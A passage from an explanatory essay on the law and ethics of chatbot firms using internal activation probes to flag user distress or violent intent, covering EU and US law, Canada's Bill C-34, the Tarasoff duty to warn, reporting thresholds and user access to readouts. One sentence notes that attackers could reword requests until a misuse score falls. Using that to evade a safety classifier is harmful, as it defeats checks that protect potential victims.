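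It's also unclear how far the ban reaches private companies. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it covers them mainly when they act for the police or when a law requires them to predict particular crimes, and that it usually doesn't cover companies protecting their own business. A law that required chatbot companies to identify future attackers could therefore bring their detectors within the ban.

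The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer a person's "emotions or intentions", but only from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The rules ban such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, and regulate them elsewhere.

A distress probe on typed chats therefore seems to fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, inferring emotion from the content of a text does not use biometric data, but inferring it from the way someone types does. The rules would cover an employer that monitored its staff's faces for sadness, but probably not one that measured sadness from their messages to a chatbot. Voice chats may be different, because the activations could carry information about how the user sounds. One could also argue that writing style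 is a behavioral characteristic, especially since some models can identify authors by it, but the guidelines suggest otherwise for ordinary text analysis. The GDPR applies in all of these cases.

### When a company may or must tell the police

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers of communication services to the public from disclosing the content of messages. But it lets a provider give relevant messages to the government if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

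US law allows a provider to disclose a user's messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to. It does require providers to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, though not to search for it. The Stored Communications Act, which governs emergency disclosure, sets no minimum accuracy for the provider's belief that there is an emergency. A specific threat would support that belief much better than a high probe score, since nearly everyone with such a score may be harmless. The emergency must also require disclosure "without delay", which fits a user who plans to attack tonight better than one who attacks eight months later, as in Tumbler Ridge. It's unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it in 1986 for messages between people.

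The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for hosting services, which must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a past, current or likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is disputed. The Act imposes no general duty to look for such information, so a company that runs a detector may take on a reporting duty that a competitor without one avoids.

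A proposed Canadian law would require companies to disclose their rules for notifying the police, but would not require them to notify the police. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on June 10, covers chatbots that people can use to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Operators would have to describe their criteria, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police of content that suggests someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to state how many notifications they made, to which police forces and in what circumstances, although the public version would omit the circumstances.

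OpenAI doesn't publish the number of users it refers to the police for threatening violence, so these disclosures would be useful. But the bill doesn't specifically require companies to state how many flagged users they decided not to report or how many reports turned out to be justified. Without those figures, nobody outside a company could calculate its detector's precision.

The bill's chatbot rules don't require anyone to report a dangerous user to the police. They let the government require further measures for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, which might leave room for a reporting duty later. In November, experts were still urging members of Parliament to pass the bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

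Other changes may follow. According to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney promised action in Parliament this fall, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

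### The duty to warn

The idea that a company should have to act on a user's threats draws on the law on therapists. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

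The argument for extending this duty to chatbots is that a user may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, and a company that learns of a threat can easily make a phone call. If the threat is serious, a possible victim's life matters more than the user's privacy. It would also be strange to require a therapist with 40 patients to act but not a rich company with a monitoring department.

The legal obstacle is that the duty depends on a special relationship between therapist and patient. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, argues that chatbots don't have this relationship with users under current law (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). OpenAI makes a similar argument in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University adds that therapists are licensed,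 trained to assess threats and bound by professional standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability.

The second half of the *Tarasoff* rule is especially difficult to apply to an internal readout. Courts can ask what a competent therapist should have concluded, but no professional standard exists for how high an activation score must be before a company should act. If a high score alone created a duty, companies would have a reason not to measure it, and large penalties for missed cases would give them a reason to report almost everyone. The duty would make more sense if it depended on what the company's reviewers knew from the conversation, such as a named victim or a plan.

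*Tarasoff* also shows that a report may not be enough, since the police had spoken to Poddar before the killing.

### Four uses of the same signal

A company could use a reading of distress or harmful intent to shape one reply, offer help, send the chat to a human reviewer, or report the user. Whether a use is justified depends on how often the reading is right and how much harm a mistake does. In a simple calculation, acting is worthwhile if

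precision > harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + benefit of a correct alarm)

Suppose an unnecessary helpline message does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 50 units of good. Sending the message is then worthwhile at a precision above about 2%. Suppose an unnecessary police visit does 100 units of harm and preventing an attack does 10,000 units of good. If the police always prevented the attack, a precision of about 1% would be enough. If they prevented only one in ten, the expected benefit of a correct report would fall to 1,000 units and the required precision would rise to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement about reporting is over how bad a mistaken visit is and how often a report would work.

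Using a model's inference about a user only to make one reply more cautious requires no stored record and involves no other person, and the next message can correct a mistake. Chat models already adjust to their users, so using a tested signal may be better than leaving the adjustment to chance. The main objection is that users can't see the adjustment. A novelist who gets a vague answer about poisons may never learn that the model classified them as dangerous. The same mechanism can treat people unequally in ways unrelated to safety. In one example from *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the model recommend cheaper travel. One such reply does little harm, but millions could amount to unnoticed discrimination.

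Giving a suicidal user a helpline number takes little effort and might save a life. Bill C-34 would require chatbots to do more when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone. They would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where they can talk to a person.

That rule applies to what a user "expresses", so distress that shows only in the model's activations would probably not trigger it. Extending the rule to such signs would reach people who hide how bad they feel, but it would also interrupt many who are only sad. Someone who has confided in a chatbot may take the interruption as a rejection and say less next time. When the reading is uncertain, a gentle question within the conversation would be better, and it would let the user correct the reading.

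A human reviewer can notice that a violent scene belongs to a novel, or look across sessions and see that a user has brought up the same school in ten different chats. Kitson reports that Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that current technology can't reliably distinguish a crime writer from someone planning a crime, and that recognizing a credible threat requires looking at behavior across several sessions.

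Human review also means that strangers read private conversations, most of them written by harmless people. It doesn't remove bias in the detector. Sharma warns that monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups disproportionately because of biases in the training data. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1,000 people in one group and 500 in another of the same size, and reviewers clear 90% of both. The first group still has 100 people under false suspicion and the second has 50, although the reviewers treated both groups alike. Companies would have to measure error rates by group both before and after review.

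**Reporting a person.** The best arguments for reporting are the duty to warn and the police's ability to check for weapons, earlier threats and other evidence that a company can't see. The arguments against it are also stronger than those against the other three actions, because a false report can put an innocent person in danger and is hard to undo. Jenin Younes, a civil rights attorney, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. An opinion article on Bill C-34 in the Epoch Times objects that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would encourage companies to act as intermediaries between users and the police, even though the bill's chatbot rules don't require reports.

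Fear of being reported could also stop people from seeking help. Kitson's article raises the concern that constant monitoring could discourage people from using chatbots for mental health support or personal reflection. The detector would then have much less evidence about the people it was meant to help, while someone planning an attack could switch to a model running on their own computer. The size of this effect is unknown and probably depends on whether companies report rare, specific threats or anyone with a high score.

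A company can much more easily justify using a readout of the model's activations to choose which conversations a reviewer reads first than using it as evidence in a report. The police can investigate a threat or a named target, but they can do little with a score of 0.93. If a careful reviewer finds nothing alarming in the conversation, the company should not report the user because of the activations alone.

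### Showing users their own readout

The dashboard study let users see and change what a chatbot assumed about them. There is a good case for letting users do the same with any label a company stores about them. Users know their own age and often their mood, so they can correct errors that researchers would miss. They could also see when a chatbot was treating them as poor, foreign or suspicious.

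European users already have some rights of this kind. The GDPR lets people request their personal data and, when Article 22 applies, meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain in an understandable way the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. A list of 4,096 probe weights would not be enough either. The Digital Omnibus would exempt some companies from giving users certain information in advance, but according to Taylor Wessing, the exemption would not cover companies that make automated decisions, including by profiling.

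Giving users full access to these readings would also cause problems. An attacker who could watch a misuse score change would reword a request until the score fell. Seeing "suicide risk: high" might hurt a user in crisis, and an abusive partner who shares the device might see it too. Some readings are so unreliable that displaying them as numbers would make them seem more trustworthy than they are.

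These objections apply mainly to live safety scores. A company could let users see, correct or delete the lasting labels it keeps about them, such as age or income. For safety scores, it could explain what the system looks for, whether people review the flags, and when the company contacts the police, without showing the score during a chat. Some of the people in Kitson's article want companies to at least tell users explicitly whether they monitor chats and under what conditions they share chats with the police.
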